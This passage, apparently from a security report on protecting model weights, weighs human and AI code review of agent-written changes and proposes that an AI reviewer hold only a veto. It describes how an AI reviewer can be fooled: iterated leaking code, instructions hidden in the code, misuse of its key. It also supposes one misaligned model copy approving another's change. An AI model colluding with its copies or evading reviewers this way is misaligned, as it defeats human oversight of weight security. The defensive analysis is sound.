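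*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that, in open-source projects, people reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that it depends heavily on who submits the change. For "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

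*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review. Changes from people with little stake in the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. A project worried about sabotage would want to scrutinize newcomers' changes more closely than core members', since it has less reason to trust newcomers.

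A key service that requires code review would keep unreviewed changes by AI agents away from the model weights, but reviewers under pressure to ship may sign code they have not read.

AI-written code also weakens the rule that one person signs as author and another as reviewer. If an agent wrote the change, the "author" may be an engineer who asked for it and never read it, which leaves only one reader. For software that handles decrypted weights, the company should treat the agent as an untrusted author and require two people to sign as reviewers. The engineer who requested the change can be one of them, but must read it first. This rule doubles the reading, so it is practical only for a small part of the company's code.

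### Can an AI reviewer count as the second person?

A company short of human reviewers could let an AI model provide the second signature. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 39% to 46% of the developers surveyed already used AI to write review comments that a person then checked, and 13% to 23% let it write comments autonomously. Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed change, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. Claude also writes most of the code, so it often reviews its own work.

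An AI reviewer can read every line quickly and without tiring, so it may well catch mistakes that a hurried colleague would miss. But a second approver also has to be independent of the author, and two copies of the same model are not independent of each other. If the model misses a certain flaw when writing code, it will probably miss the same flaw when reviewing it.

Let $s$ be the share of the author's flaws that the reviewing model cannot recognise, and $d$ the chance that it spots any other flaw. It then catches a share of

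$$(1-s)\,d$$

Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of the flaws outside the blind spots it shares with the author ($d$ = 90%). It then catches 81% of flaws overall if it shares 10% of the author's blind spots, and 36% if it shares 60%. These numbers are invented, because no published study appears to measure how often an AI author and an AI reviewer miss the same flaw.

Choosing a model from another vendor should reduce $s$, but does not make the reviewer reliable. Sambrook and Sovio placed an AI judge between agents and the signing key, using a different model for the judge than for the agents. The judge stopped every substitute file with an unrelated name, but approved the substitute in all 60 trials where the name was plausible. The test was harsh because the judge saw details such as the file's name and size but not its contents, and a code reviewer has much more information. Sambrook and Sovio's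 guarantee depends on the hash or on a person, not on the judge.

A dishonest administrator also has more ways to defeat an AI reviewer than a human one. The administrator could test many versions of the leaking code on a private copy of the model until one passes, whereas a colleague who saw many suspicious drafts would start asking questions. The code could contain hidden instructions to the reviewer. Whoever runs the AI reviewer could also change its settings or use its signing key. Attestation can prove which model and instructions produced a review, but the company then needs people to approve that model and those instructions.

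The SL5 draft treats a misaligned model as an insider. If one copy of that model writes a change and another copy approves it, the change satisfies the two-party rule without anyone having to recruit an accomplice.

An AI reviewer should therefore not count towards the required number of signatures, but it can have a veto. Let $A$ be the set of people on the current list who have signed a change, and let $v$ be 1 if the AI reviewer found no serious problem. The key service would accept a software change only if

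$$\#A \geq k_t \;\wedge\; v = 1$$

If the AI reviewer can only veto, a faulty or corrupted one could delay a good version but could not supply a missing approval for a bad one. The company needs a way to overrule a mistaken veto, such as requiring the higher threshold of $m_t$ signatures. Replacing the AI reviewer or changing its instructions should also require $m_t$ signatures.

The veto can still do harm if people stop reading the code because the AI has already checked it. Human reviewers may also rely on the model that wrote a change to explain it. In *Level Up!*, 79% of respondents used AI to understand changes or guide their review. Most also checked whether the AI's comments were valid, which exposes false alarms but not flaws the AI failed to mention. For software that handles the weights, at least one reviewer should read the code and write down what it does before opening an AI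 summary.
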